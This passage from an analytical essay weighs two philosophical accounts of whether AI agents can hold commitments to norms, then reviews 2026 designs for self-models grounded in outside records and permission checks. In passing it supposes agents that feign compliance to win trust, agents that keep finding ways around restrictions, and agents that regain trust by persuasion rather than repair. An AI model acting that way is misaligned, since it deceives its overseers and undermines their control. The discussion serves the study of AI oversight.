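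Fleig-Goldstein finds weak commitments in existing models. GPT-3 would often accept a user's false claim that 3 + 3 is 7, whereas GPT-4 kept answering 6. He takes this as a limited commitment to norms of rationality. He also describes image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised, and drew another. He thinks such repeated failures show that the models' commitment is strongly limited, though newer models handle these cases better. He mentions Constitutional AI as one way to strengthen self-correction. It trains a model to criticise and revise its answers according to written principles.

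A simpler explanation for the arithmetic example is that engineers may have trained GPT-4 to resist false corrections of this kind. That would change how it responds to them without giving it a general ability to adapt. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need to vary the pressure on the model in ways that training is unlikely to have covered.

The claim of sufficiency also has awkward consequences. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster could be committed to toasting if it fetched its own bread and coped without mains power, and even that a stream finding its way round obstacles might have a very weak commitment to flowing downhill. Neither could accept criticism, although his initial idea of commitment included the ability to do so. He also accepts that an agent that recycles only to win people's trust is committed to recycling as a means of deceiving them. An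 agent might likewise stay out of the database only until it no longer needed people's trust.

Necessity is easier to defend for demanding norms than for simple prohibitions. An agent without a password never enters the database, whatever else changes. Fleig-Goldstein would not call this commitment, because none of those changes makes it harder for the agent to stay out. But the operator may still prefer that agent to B. Commitment matters most where no technical barrier can enforce the norm, such as when an agent has to read confidential letters and decide what it may repeat.

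The capacity can serve any goal, as the shell-game robot's predictions can. On this account, an agent that keeps finding new ways around its restrictions is strongly committed to getting around them.

### The case against

Fenoglio holds that no amount of self-modelling gives a machine normative standing, which is a recognised place among those who can make commitments and answer for them. He relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion. In that account, a speaker who asserts something makes a commitment, and other speakers keep track of her commitments, ask for her reasons and hold her to the consequences.

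Fenoglio argues that when people converse with language models, only the people do this. They decide whether an output is correct and bear responsibility if they act on it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. The introspection experiments show that a model's reports depend on its internal states, but not that anyone can hold the model to those reports as commitments. If models became more capable, people would only be more tempted to treat them as accountable.

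Ability does not always confer standing. In many countries a 17-year-old can withdraw from most contracts, however well she understood them when she signed. But the law sets an age limit largely because adults usually have the judgement that contracts require, so ability can be a good reason to grant standing even if it does not create it. Fenoglio's argument gives no guidance on when people should grant standing. He leaves open whether machines could acquire it within future institutions, a question that also arises for software agents that report and suspend one another and hear one another's appeals.

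Tom's dispute with Wikipedia fits his account fairly well. Editors challenged and blocked the agent, which looks like holding it to a norm. But they also asked whether a person was behind it, and who, so they seem to have been looking for someone who could answer for its edits.

Fenoglio states that no behavioural evidence could meet his criterion. A better benchmark therefore could not overturn his argument, but an operator also cannot use the argument to judge which of two agents is more likely to leave its scope. Fleig-Goldstein's test allows that comparison, whether or not one calls the result commitment.

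The two positions lead to much the same practice for present agents. Fleig-Goldstein says that systems with weak capacities for self-correction depend on human monitoring, and Fenoglio says that responsibility cannot pass to them. They would disagree about an agent that kept to its norms under every pressure anyone could devise. Fleig-Goldstein would consider it committed and accountable, whereas Fenoglio would first ask whether people had given it a place where it could bear the consequences of its mistakes.

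### Self-models that depend on outside evidence

Two designs from 2026 would make a self-model less dependent on the agent's own descriptions of itself. In Yang's proposal, the self-model covers an agent's identity, goals, abilities, limits, tools and history, but separate services write the authoritative fields. The agent's identity and permissions come from signed documents, estimates of its abilities from benchmarks and completed tasks, and its history from tamper-evident logs. The language model may interpret and summarise these records but cannot change them.

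Suppose an agent says it can prepare tax returns, and it got 62 of 80 test returns right. Its success rate is 78 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 68 to 87 per cent. If the task requires a rate above 80 per cent, these results do not yet justify letting the agent work alone, however confident it sounds.

Yang applies the same principle to agents that improve themselves. The system accepts a change only if it improves performance enough on tasks the agent has not practised on and passes safety checks. The agent cannot alter the evaluator, its permissions or the shutdown mechanism, and the system refuses any action that lacks a required permission. This is a position paper by a company author, with no implementation, so nobody has measured how well the design works or what resources it needs.

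*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes an agent that keeps one model of the world and another of itself. Its self-awareness function checks conditions the agent needs to operate, such as a charged battery, working software and acceptance by others. When a condition fails, the agent lists possible remedies, removes those that are impossible or that norms forbid, and picks the most useful of the rest.

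One of Sifakis's examples is a factory robot whose faulty sensors make it deliver parcels to the wrong places. Other machines and supervisors stop relying on it, and the robot treats this loss of trust as a sign that something is wrong. It might then request a sensor check or offer to make test deliveries. The loss of trust is evidence from outside the robot, which a battery gauge cannot provide. But others' trust is an imperfect measure of reliability. Sifakis also lists a change in communication style among the ways an agent might regain acceptance, and a persuasive agent could regain it that way without repairing anything. Yang's test records would be harder to improve by persuasion.

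Sifakis thinks that to respect norms, agents would have to act intentionally, understand the norms, answer for their actions and bear the consequences, which current AI systems do not do. He does not claim that his architecture already produces such agents. Yang's outside controls avoid some of these difficulties, because a permission check works whether or not the agent understands the reason for it. But like the rules for care robots, a permission check covers only limits that somebody has written down.
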